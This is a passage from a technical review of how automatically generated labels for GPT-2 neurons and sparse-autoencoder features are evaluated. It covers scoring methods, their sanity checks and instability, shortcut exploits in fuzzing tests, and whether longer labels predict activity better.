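P = 1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", then n = 0.001 and P = 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005, or about one in 200. In the other 199 cases the label gets a perfect score. The researchers would need 693 random passages instead of five to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

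This calculation leaves out the top passages. A text that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too, so the real chance is probably higher for these two years. The estimate is more realistic when the false part of a label rarely appears near the true part.

Even if "2001" did appear, the score would hardly change. Suppose "2000" occurs once in each of the five top passages, with equal activation each time, and "2001" occurs once in a random passage. The scorer predicts full activity at these six tokens and none at the other 634. The correlation is then 0.91, well above 0.8, even though the label is wrong about one of its two years.

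Top-and-random sampling is likewise weak at catching any false prediction about rare text. This weakness also explains why "stop" could score well for the "don't stop" neuron. The audit avoids the problem by drawing its test sentences from the label itself, so every kind of input the label covers has a good chance of appearing. Later work confirms the weakness. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision, and top-and-random sampling fails the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).

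### Encoded and used information

Even a label with perfect precision and recall may describe information that GPT-2 encodes but doesn't use. This matters to anyone trying to change a model's behaviour by editing its neurons, because editing a neuron the model doesn't use will have no effect.

Huang and colleagues test whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its label by swapping the neuron's value between two inputs. They need a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on that concept. For a neuron labelled "years", the task could be to complete "The year after 2000 is". They run the model on this prompt and record the neuron's value, then run it on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the year in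 this task.

For the full experiment, they grouped about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total, under six broad concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Each concept had two tasks, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres. For each task they collected at least 30 inputs that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and made 256 random pairs from them. They then measured the percentage of pairs in which the output changed as expected after the swap.

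One neuron might have too little influence to change an answer, so the researchers swapped groups of them. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score for labels about the concept, and swapped the top 1%, then 6%, 12% and so on up to the whole layer. They compared each group with two others of the same size. One was random, and the other contained the neurons that were most active on the relevant words and least active on the rest, regardless of their labels.

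On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. The labels beat random choice only on numbers, and there they still did far worse than direct measurement. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best direct measurements accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, so that layer did have a small group of important neurons to find. The researchers never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

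This result is weaker evidence against the top labels than it seems, because the experiment also included lower-scoring ones. One per cent of a layer is 64 neurons, and 64 from each of the 48 layers makes 3,072, which is more than the number of labels that scored at least 0.8. Most of the 80,000 labels scored much lower. The 300 labels in the first part of the audit are better evidence about GPT-4's best work.

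Ablation scoring and the swap test both involve changing the neuron, but a label can do well on one and badly on the other. In ablation scoring, predictions that closely match the real activations will preserve the model's output whatever the neuron does, whereas the swap test requires the neuron to carry the particular concept in the label. The swap test results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the ablation scores, which broadly agreed with the correlation scores.

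### The labels as hypotheses

OpenAI had warned about most of this when it released the labels. It noted that the vast majority scored poorly, and that some neurons might be too complicated for a short description or represent concepts people have no words for. The labels left out the neurons' effects. They also described a correlation rather than a mechanism, so even high-scoring labels might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The audit mainly showed how large these problems were for the labels that seemed most reliable.

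The recorded activations were also slightly wrong. OpenAI's researchers reported that they had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of one of its functions, in an August 2023 update to the project's code page reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. For the smallest GPT-2 model, activations were typically off by 0.009, and one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of that size probably had little effect on labels based on a neuron's strongest activity.

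The labels were still useful as starting points for research. An F1 of 0.56 is far better than chance, and a researcher looking for neurons that respond to colours would save a great deal of time by starting with those labelled "color-related words". Huang and colleagues accept this use, but they think it would be risky to rely on the labels for tasks that require them to be correct.

Treating a label as a hypothesis can also improve it. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its label and then revised the label based on the neuron's responses to them. For the label about small or minor changes, an obvious counterexample would have been a sentence about a drastic change. *NeuronScope* (2026), which covers neurons in three open models, repeatedly revises its explanations using the neuron's activations as feedback and separates the different patterns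 a neuron responds to. Its explanations get higher correlation scores than explanations a model writes in a single attempt. The higher scores mean more if the test passages include text that could prove the explanations wrong.

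## Which automatic scores notice a label that says too much?

Researchers can check a scoring method by taking a correct label, making it wrong in a known way and scoring it again. If the score doesn't fall, the method can't detect that kind of mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* applies this check to 18 scoring methods, including most of the common ones, and only five pass.

### Two sanity checks

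The paper explains the idea with an imaginary neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test set has two pictures of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the correct label, "dog" and "cat" are too narrow, and "animal" is too broad.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
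| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. It always ranks labels in the same order as F1. If the correct label is "pet", then "animal" also has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" also have perfect precision. Only IoU and F1 are higher for "pet" than for any of the other labels.

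The missing labels test extends this to real units. The researchers take the list of inputs that fit a correct label and remove a random half, which imitates adding an unwarranted qualifier to the label. In the extra labels test, they double the list by adding random inputs that don't fit, which imitates a label that is far too broad. A score passes if both changes lower it for more than 90% of units. They used real units from image and language models, and idealised units that match a concept perfectly.

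Recall fell for 99% of the real units in the missing labels test but for none in the extra labels test. Precision had the opposite weakness, and on the idealised units it never fell when half the labels were missing. The five scores that pass are F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages) and the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC, which combines precision and recall across all activation thresholds.

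Most of the failures occur when units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 100 texts out of 100,000, and a label fits those 100 and another 100 besides. Half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, and its F1 is 0.67. But its accuracy, the share of all texts it sorts correctly, is 99.9%, because nearly all the texts neither fit the label nor activate the unit. When units were active on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall could detect an overly broad label. Many of the scores could not do so for rarely active units, which include SAE features by design.

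The choice of test passages can also make a good scoring method fail. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs, but it fails the extra labels test with OpenAI's top-and-random sampling. With 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of the real units. Half of this sample is the text that activates the unit most, so the score behaves more like recall.

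Tests that ask a language model to write text fitting the label have the opposite bias, giving high scores to labels that are too narrow. All the text they produce fits the label, so they can't show what the label leaves out.

Passing both sanity checks is a minimum requirement, since a score could still fail in other ways. The checks also use random additions and deletions, whereas the errors in real labels are more systematic, such as "animal" for "pet". But the results were almost the same when the researchers replaced the random additions with real broader categories.

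### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, a scorer picks out the snippets that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues introduced it along with fuzzing, a variant in which some tokens in each snippet are marked and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. Both cost less than a fifth as much as simulation.

Comparing fuzzing and detection scores can help identify a label that gives the right words but not the right context, since such a label can score high on fuzzing and low on detection. Suppose a feature is active on "the" in legal documents, and its label is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the scorer gets some snippets with "the" marked and others with different words marked, and the label is enough to tell them apart. In detection, the snippets are unmarked and nearly all contain "the", so the label hardly helps.

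With a less common word, both tests may miss the error. Researchers usually report the results as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

For the unit that is active on 100 texts out of 100,000, a label twice as broad as it should be fits all 100 of these and only 100 of the other 99,900, so balanced accuracy is 0.9995 if the scorer applies the label correctly. A label half as broad as it should be fits only 50 of the 100 active texts, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.75. The F1 score is 0.67 in both cases. Consistent with this arithmetic, balanced accuracy fails the extra labels test and passes the missing labels test on real units.

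Detection and fuzzing therefore penalise some kinds of added detail and encourage others. A false qualifier lowers the score because the label no longer covers some of the active examples. An extra alternative barely lowers it, because text that fits only the alternative rarely appears among the inactive examples. When it is unclear whether a feature concerns stopping, quitting or ending, an explainer can list all three with little effect on its score. Leaving out a true qualifier has just as little effect.

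*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that machine-written labels tend to be too broad. It includes hard negatives among the inactive examples to correct this. EleutherAI had tried something similar by taking examples from neighbouring features, but did not fully account for features that are active on the same text.

The standard tests contain few hard negatives. For each feature, *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for SAEs, has the scorer judge 14 sequences, of which ten are random, two are among the most activating, and two are chosen with a preference for strong activity. If the random sequences are all inactive, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 out of 14, or 71%. A narrow label is also unlikely to fail on the four active sequences, because they come mostly from the feature's strongest activity.

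When EleutherAI's researchers inspected individual results, they found that fuzzing "utterly fails" on wrongly marked examples, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. They suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer.

Fuzzing nevertheless agrees best with people. Paulo and colleagues had human raters judge 81 labels against 700 snippets on a four-point scale, from labels unrelated to the text to labels that describe the activation of its tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two methods that need less compute did much worse. One compares numerical representations of the label and the text, and got 0.32. The other measures whether the label makes the text easier to predict, and got 0.34. The top of the rating scale makes sense only for text on which the feature is active, so the ratings probably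 reflect mostly recall, and agreeing with them doesn't show that a score can detect a broad label.

### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace the single score with four, each of which responds to a different fault.

Clarity measures whether text written to fit the label activates the unit. A language model writes the text, and the researchers compare the unit's activity on it with its activity on random natural text. If A is the chance that a generated text produces more activity than a natural one, then

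clarity = |2A − 1|

This score is 1 if the two groups separate completely and 0 if they do not differ. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text alone. A language model rates each text as clearly, partly or not at all expressing the concept, and the formula compares the "clearly" and "not at all" groups, leaving out the "partly" group.

Purity measures whether the unit's strongest activity is exclusive to the concept. It is based on what share of the text at or above each level of activity expresses the concept. Puri and colleagues call that share precision, but by the definitions used here it is closer to recall, because it is the share of active text that fits the label. Purity is low when a unit responds to several unrelated things and the label mentions only one.

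The fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the unit's effect. The researchers raise or lower the unit's activation by various amounts while the model writes, and record how often the concept appears in the output:

faithfulness = (highest share of outputs with the concept − share with the unit set to zero) ÷ (1 − share with the unit set to zero)

If no setting produces more of the concept, faithfulness is 0.

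One of their examples is a feature that is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt". Its label was "belt". On natural text, the label scored high on both responsiveness and purity. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts rarely produces that expression. This label needed more detail, and clarity was the only one of the three activity scores that revealed it.

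Such labels are common for SAE features. Puri and colleagues found a group of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, whose labels were close to the concept but not exact. The problem was worse in larger SAEs. For Neuronpedia's labels, average clarity fell from 0.43 in an SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.29 in one with about 65,000, while responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so the explainer has more trouble describing each one exactly.

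Puri and colleagues tested neuron labels from an explainer that other researchers had trained to get high simulation scores. The top 10% of labels by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Choosing labels by simulation score therefore favoured neurons that were also strongly active on inputs the label didn't describe.

Faithfulness is the only one of the four scores that bears on claims about what a unit does. It averaged less than 0.3 for SAE features with every labelling method and was close to zero for ordinary neurons. A low score doesn't prove that the label is false, since one unit may have too little influence to change the output. The labels with the highest faithfulness came from a method that uses only the words a feature makes more likely. Those labels had lower clarity than labels written from activating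 text, so a label that predicts a unit's effect well may be poor at predicting when the unit is active.

### How steady the scores are

A score that can detect an error in principle may still be too noisy to rely on. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity) change when researchers vary parts of the labelling pipeline that should not matter. The experiments used SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

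The measure of steadiness is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

It is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time and around 0 if a feature's score on one occasion doesn't help predict its score on the next. Estimates can be slightly negative. Values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

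| Score | New draw of activating examples | Same label, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when a label was reworded without changing its meaning. But when examples were redrawn at random from the same collection of text, a feature's earlier score barely predicted its new one. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another.

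These results affect any comparison between a short label and a long one. If both labels are scored on the same examples, the difference in their simulation or detection scores probably reflects what the labels mean, but it may not hold for other examples. If they are scored on different examples, the difference may have nothing to do with the labels.

Fuzzing agreed best with human raters in the earlier study, but here its scores changed even when a label was only reworded. The two findings don't contradict each other, since they come from different models and features, but this instability makes fuzzing a poor choice for judging small changes to a label.

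The study also compared three SAE designs. On Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and SAE design for less than 7%. For every score and both models, the pipeline choices together mattered more than the design. Averages over many features were much steadier than individual scores, so the instability is easy to overlook in papers that report only averages. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that the measures in *SAEBench* also varied more than researchers had assumed when the same SAE was tested again with a different random seed.

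Some of the variation may be genuine. For instance, a feature active mainly on computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where specialised features are a less likely explanation. The study used only one scorer and one layer in each model, so the exact figures may not hold in other set-ups.

### Passing the test without the label

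A good score should depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tests this by looking for simple rules that get high scores without using the label or the meaning of the text.

The main example comes from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of past fuzzing tests. In a typical test, the scorer sees 20 snippets on which the feature is active and five on which it is not. In each active snippet, the program that builds the test marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's highest. In each inactive snippet, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which is the average number with any activation per active snippet, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so the inactive snippets get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the active ones.

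Anyone who knows how many marks the program gives to inactive snippets can pass the test by counting. Chen's rule answers "inactive" whenever a snippet has that many marks. On 1,001 stored tests covering 500 GPT-2 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

The rule has an advantage over the scorers because Chen tells it how many marks the inactive snippets carry. A version without this information, which assumes that the snippets with the most marks are the inactive ones, still beat the scorers on 500 further features, by 0.902 to 0.844. The result was inconclusive on a much smaller set of tests for Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the published code.

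Other tests have different shortcuts. Chen examined OpenAI's top and random passages for 400 GPT-2 neurons. Predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it gave a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. The comparison isn't fair, because the shortcut uses the real activations, but it shows how much of the score can come from separating active passages from inactive ones. A label that gives only the general topic of the active passages can raise the score in this way without identifying the words that matter.

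Chen also built a test without most of these clues, by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random positions around the activity and adding random windows. The scorers were Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers instead of writing text, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Both clearly used the labels. Over 49 features, the mean correlation between predicted and real activations fell from 0.331 with the real label to 0.013 with another feature's label for Jev, and from 0.194 to 0.019 for Llama.

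This shuffled-label control shows that the label as a whole carries information, but not that every part of it does. A shuffled label is wrong throughout, so even a scorer that used only the first few words would do much better with the real one. GPT-4's "proper names" label, with its list of mathematicians, scientists and artists, could pass the control because of its first two words alone.

The counting rule shows that the test is poor, since counting marks is enough to pass it, but it is limited evidence against published results because the language models may not have been counting. Chen rebuilt the stored tests so that active and inactive snippets had matching marks. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, which is chance, while the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Llama apparently had not relied on the marks.

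Chen also found no evidence that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's snippets and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a planned test found no harm to the rankings. But that test wasn't very sensitive. When Chen deliberately added a misleading clue to half of the features, the test missed the harm in all 200 trials. Published rankings may be right, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 on its own gives little information about how good a label is.

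### Random networks and random features

Even a score that depends on the label doesn't show that the network has learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on versions of Pythia whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, leaving networks that had learned nothing about language. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the random network's features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained network. In the smallest models, the trained network did better. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained network random noise in place of its usual representation of each token, so fuzzing doesn't give high scores in every case.

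The labels for the random networks may well have been accurate. Features in these networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens, which can happen because a random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time. "The word 'Wednesday'" would be a correct label for such a feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, and a simple feature with an obvious label can score as well as an abstract one.

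Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version froze the feature directions at their random starting values, and another let them move only slightly from those values. A third froze the weights that determine which text activates each feature. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The comparison comes from a single training run, so the small difference may not be meaningful.

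Labels can still be useful for predicting when a unit is active, but these results show that a high score doesn't support the further claim readers often take from a label, that the network has learned the concept and represents it in this unit.

A high score may also depend more on the feature than on the label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) rates features without using labels. In its intruder test, a model looks for the one inactive example among several active ones, which is easy if the active examples have something obvious in common. Across 56 features, accuracy on this test correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.74 and with detection scores at 0.59. Features with an obvious pattern get high scores with or without a label, and a label that adds a few unsupported words to an obvious pattern will probably still score well.

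### Broad, narrow and padded labels

Whether a score can detect an overly broad or overly narrow label depends mainly on which inputs the test uses.

| Test | Detects a label that is too broad | Detects a label that is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the most activating text | No | Yes |
| Activity on text written to fit the label, as in FADE's clarity | Yes | No |
| Simulation on top and random passages | Rarely | Usually |
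| Detection or fuzzing with random inactive examples | Rarely | Usually |
| F1, IoU or correlation on a large representative sample | Yes | Yes |

None of these tests is designed to detect padding. All 18 scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* depend only on the unit's activity on each input and whether the input fits the label. Padding changes neither, so a padded label gets the same score as the plain one if the scorer understands both correctly. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores don't account for length. They think shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to reflect this in later scores.

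Extra words might confuse a scorer or help it slightly. The rewording experiments suggest that these effects are small for simulation and detection but could be large for fuzzing, though those experiments reworded labels without deliberately padding them.

For the same reason, activity tests don't check claims about a unit's purpose. Those claims need a test that changes the unit, such as FADE's faithfulness score. Intervention scoring, a similar method from Paulo and colleagues, measures how much easier the label is to guess after reading text that the model wrote with the feature altered. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on intervention scoring.

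The usual scores also don't measure whether a label distinguishes a unit from similar ones. In the human annotations that McCann reanalysed, 82% of features shared their annotation with at least one other. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features shared, might predict each of them well without distinguishing it from the rest. McCann proposes a discrimination score, in which the scorer compares a text that activates only the feature in question with a text that activates only a similar feature. If the label fits both texts equally well, the scorer can only guess, and the score is about 0.5. McCann describes the procedure but reports no results, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection.

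McCann also offers a correction that needs less compute, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. But an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding any phrase that made the wording unique. "Plural nouns in various contexts" covers the same text as "plural nouns" and would keep its full score if no other feature had that label. The correction would then reward padding, which has no effect on the uncorrected score.

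## Do longer labels predict a model's activity better?

Longer labels predicted activity only slightly better in the one experiment that tested the question directly. Zhang and Wang had a language model write labels of different lengths for the same 2,240 SAE features. When the average length rose from 23 words to 35, accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and some of it concerns descriptions of images instead of labels.

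### The length-budget experiment

The features came from 28 SAEs, 80 from each. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was both the explainer and the scorer. For each feature, the explainer received the 20 passages where the feature was most active, along with the most active token in each. Its instructions limited the label to 15, 30 or 60 words.

In each test question, the scorer read the label and three new passages, one with strong activity, one with less, and one with little or none. It then ranked the passages by activity, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole order was right. Random guessing would be right one time in six, or about 17%.

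A ranking task can reward details that detection can't, such as which inputs activate a feature more strongly. Zhang and Wang showed this with 80 artificial features. They paired each correct label with a false one that swapped the strong and medium cases. The ranking task scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, while tests that only check whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

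| Word limit | Actual average length | Correct rankings | Dominant features compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 words | 57.32% | −4.53 points |
| 30 | 29.3 words | 58.94% | −4.05 points |
| 60 | 35.5 words | 60.18% | −4.78 points |

The explainer exceeded the shortest length limit by half and used little more than half of the longest. The experiment therefore compares medium labels with somewhat longer ones, and doesn't show how well a three-word label or a 200-word description would predict the model's activity.

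Assuming the scorer would only have guessed without a label, the first 23 words raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, or about 1.8 points per word. The next six words added about 0.26 points each, and the six after that about 0.20. Many of the first 23 words probably did nothing. With one 18-word label, the scorer got every ranking right, but nine of the words are the formula "This feature in a sparse autoencoder detects patterns of". The useful part is "commas separating elements in lists or sequences within text".

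Some of the gain may also have come from fewer labels being cut off. The 15-word instruction came with a hard cap of 40 tokens, so labels that ran well over 15 words may have stopped halfway through a claim.

Zhang and Wang ran the experiment to find out why an SAE's most dominant features have less accurate labels. A feature's dominance is its average share of all the SAE's activity on an input. Across more than 600 SAEs, labels for the most dominant quarter of features were 61.8% accurate, compared with 64.1% for the rest. If these features were simply too complicated for a short label, extra words should have helped them most. But the last column of the table shows that, relative to the 15-word limit, the gap narrowed by 0.48 points at 30 words and widened by 0.25 points at 60. Both changes were well within the margin of error.

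The overall gain is small enough that noise matters. Zhang and Wang give confidence intervals for the gap between the groups, but not for the overall gain. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 across five draws of activating examples, a spread of almost two points with no change in the instructions. Zhang and Wang's comparison is better controlled because it uses the same features at every length, but an average gain of three points is little help in predicting how any single label will score. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels whose simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729.

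Across features, longer labels did not score better. Among the dominant features, labels averaged 23.9 words for the low scorers and 22.3 for the high scorers. Perhaps the explainer writes more when it can't find a clear pattern. One label about XML, a format for structured data, listed attribute names such as "minOccurs" and "maxOccurs" but produced no correct rankings.

### Length and information in image descriptions

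Asking a model for a longer label may produce more information or only more words, and the length-budget experiment can't separate the two. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) separated them for descriptions of 5,000 photographs. Each photograph had five short descriptions written by people. GPT-4o-mini expanded one of these into a "verbose" version, which said the same thing at greater length, and a "composite" version, which added details from the other four.

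For example, one original describes three girls playing a video game together. The verbose version has "a total of three girls" and describes their game as an activity in which they are engaged. The composite version adds that the girls are young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

Thirty people compared pairs of descriptions while looking at the photograph. They preferred the composite version to the verbose one when the two were about equally long, and preferred it to the original after the researchers adjusted for length.

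The researchers then measured how well each description identified its photograph. They used CLIPScore, an automatic measure of fit between text and image, to rank all 5,000 photographs against each description. On average, the right photograph came 12th for composite descriptions, 27th for the originals and 34th for the verbose ones. Longer descriptions identified the photograph better among those written by people, but not within any type of model-written description.

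The way the researchers asked for brevity also affected specificity. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions were shorter and slightly more specific than with no length instruction. A 200-character limit produced less specific descriptions than asking for concision, even at the same length. Kapur and colleagues suggest that a hard limit may cut the text off arbitrarily, while a model asked to be concise can choose what matters.

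The result for verbose descriptions probably applies to labels too, because padding adds no information. The result for composite descriptions applies less well. Their extra details came from people who had seen the photograph, whereas raising an explainer's word limit gives it no new evidence. True details also help to identify a single photograph, but a label has to fit every input on which the unit is active, so a true detail about one snippet can make it too narrow.

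Kapur and colleagues also checked whether false details could improve the ranking. They took 37 accurate composite descriptions and had GPT-4o-mini make one detail in each false. The correct photograph's average rank fell from 17th to 31st. Tests of labels are often less sensitive to added false details.

### A hand check of 50 features

Some labels need more information, though not necessarily more words. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, generated with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline. They checked whether each label covered most of the feature's activity, held up on edge cases, had clear boundaries, mentioned any clear effect on the model's output, and took no more than two brief sentences. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one criterion.

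| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that misses the feature's activity at paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | No mention that the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges |

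The 38% could include correct labels that failed because they were hard to read, so it is not an error rate. With only 50 features, the true share for this SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

The failures need different remedies. The 89-word label needed cutting, and the researchers replaced it with 14 words about temporal information in announcements of formal events. The seven labels that missed an effect on the output needed an extra claim. The explainer could not have supported that claim from the activating snippets, so asking for a longer label would have given it room to guess.

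Parkhamchuk and Payne then tried to improve on Delphi's labels. Interpretability researchers wrote labels for 27 features after testing their own prompts and changing the features' activity. These labels covered edge cases and effects on the output, but their average detection score was 58.0%, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's.

For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A scorer that applied both labels correctly should have accepted every "so far" snippet under either one, and random inactive snippets would rarely contain the other two phrases. The low score therefore probably reflects how the scorer handled the wording rather than an error in the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne also think that qualifications confuse the scorer. If so, automatic scores may understate the value of accurate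 detail, including in the length-budget experiment, which used a small model as the scorer.

They also built an AI agent that could test its own hypotheses about a feature. On one feature, it tried 45 rephrasings of its label to gain 2%, without investigating further. Its average score was still slightly below Delphi's.

### Agreement among three explainers

Kim and colleagues looked for missing detail on a larger scale with DECODE, a tool that helps researchers find out why a label fails. It covers 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labeled every feature, and DECODE uses agreement among the three labels as a sign of reliability.

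The tool splits each label into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, which it divides equally among its phrases, so a wordy label counts no more than a brief one. The agreement score is then

group score = (explainers in the group − 1) ÷ 2 × (total weight of the group's phrases)

agreement = (sum of the group scores) ÷ 3

Suppose that all three explainers write "days of the week" and one adds "in business emails". The shared group scores 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5, and the added phrase scores 0 because only one explainer wrote it. Agreement is 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83, but would be 1 without the addition.

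So DECODE penalises a detail that only one explainer mentions. If all three mention business emails, agreement is perfect again, even if the detail is wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that explainers may share biases, so they combine agreement with automatic scores and human judgement.

Three experts each used the tool for about two hours. Each inspected a few features by hand, and a classifier then extended their judgments to the rest.

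| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

The few remaining features each split a single concept arbitrarily. For example, one was active on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature.

Only 5% to 9% of the features fall into missed syntax or missed context, the two categories in which the labels omit a shared pattern. For another 43% to 46%, the experts judged that there was no pattern to describe, and a longer label can't fix that. If these proportions are roughly right, they would help explain why extra words bring such a small average gain.

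However, Kim and colleagues found that the classifier's verdicts agreed poorly with a more careful reference set, with F1 scores between 0.23 and 0.29. The experts' own verdicts agreed better, at 0.60 to 0.65. Among the features the experts had judged by hand, 6% to 11% had labels that missed a pattern and 18% to 24% had no coherent pattern, but the tool had selected many of these features for their ambiguity. DECODE also has no category for labels that add a false detail, so these figures don't measure how often labels overclaim.

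### Labels built from paragraphs

All of these explainers worked from snippets of text. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* tests whether an explainer does better when given paragraphs from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a whole activation in prose.

The experiment used 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, the author took the five examples that activated it most strongly, cut each one off at its most active token, and had the NLA describe the model's activation at that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a label from the five descriptions. For comparison, it also wrote one label from the five original snippets and another from only the last paragraph of each description.

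All three kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. On a third test, which compares numerical representations of the label and the text, about 40% of each kind were closer to inactive examples than to active ones.

One feature shows what went wrong. Its three strongest examples were about selling on Redbubble, an online shop for printed goods. The label from the snippets named Redbubble, while the label from the NLA descriptions, "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns", also fitted the fourth example, from what looked like a honey seller's website. Neither label fitted the seventh example, a software release note, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit.

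The author blames the ordinary labels' failure on the choice of examples. The explainer saw the five strongest examples, and the test used the sixth to the fifteenth, which often had little in common with them. The NLA descriptions have a further problem because they cover everything the layer represents at that token, not just the feature.

The standard method failed too, so the experiment can't show whether NLA descriptions are better or worse evidence than snippets. It does show that paragraphs of extra text did not make up for having only five examples.

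### Which units need more words

The features that are easiest to label need few words. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted their 27 features by the share of each feature's activity that came from its most common token. The best available label scored 91.6% on average when that share was at least half and 76.7% when it was less than a tenth, although each of these groups had only five features.

For units that respond to a fixed string, extra words may add nothing. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces sentences with short expressions in a structured language, and these are about as accurate as ordinary labels. One ordinary label describes the sequence "54" as indicating "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events", while the structured version names only the symbol 54. The method is also more likely to produce the same description from a different sample of the unit's activating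 text, so the description depends less on which snippets the explainer saw.

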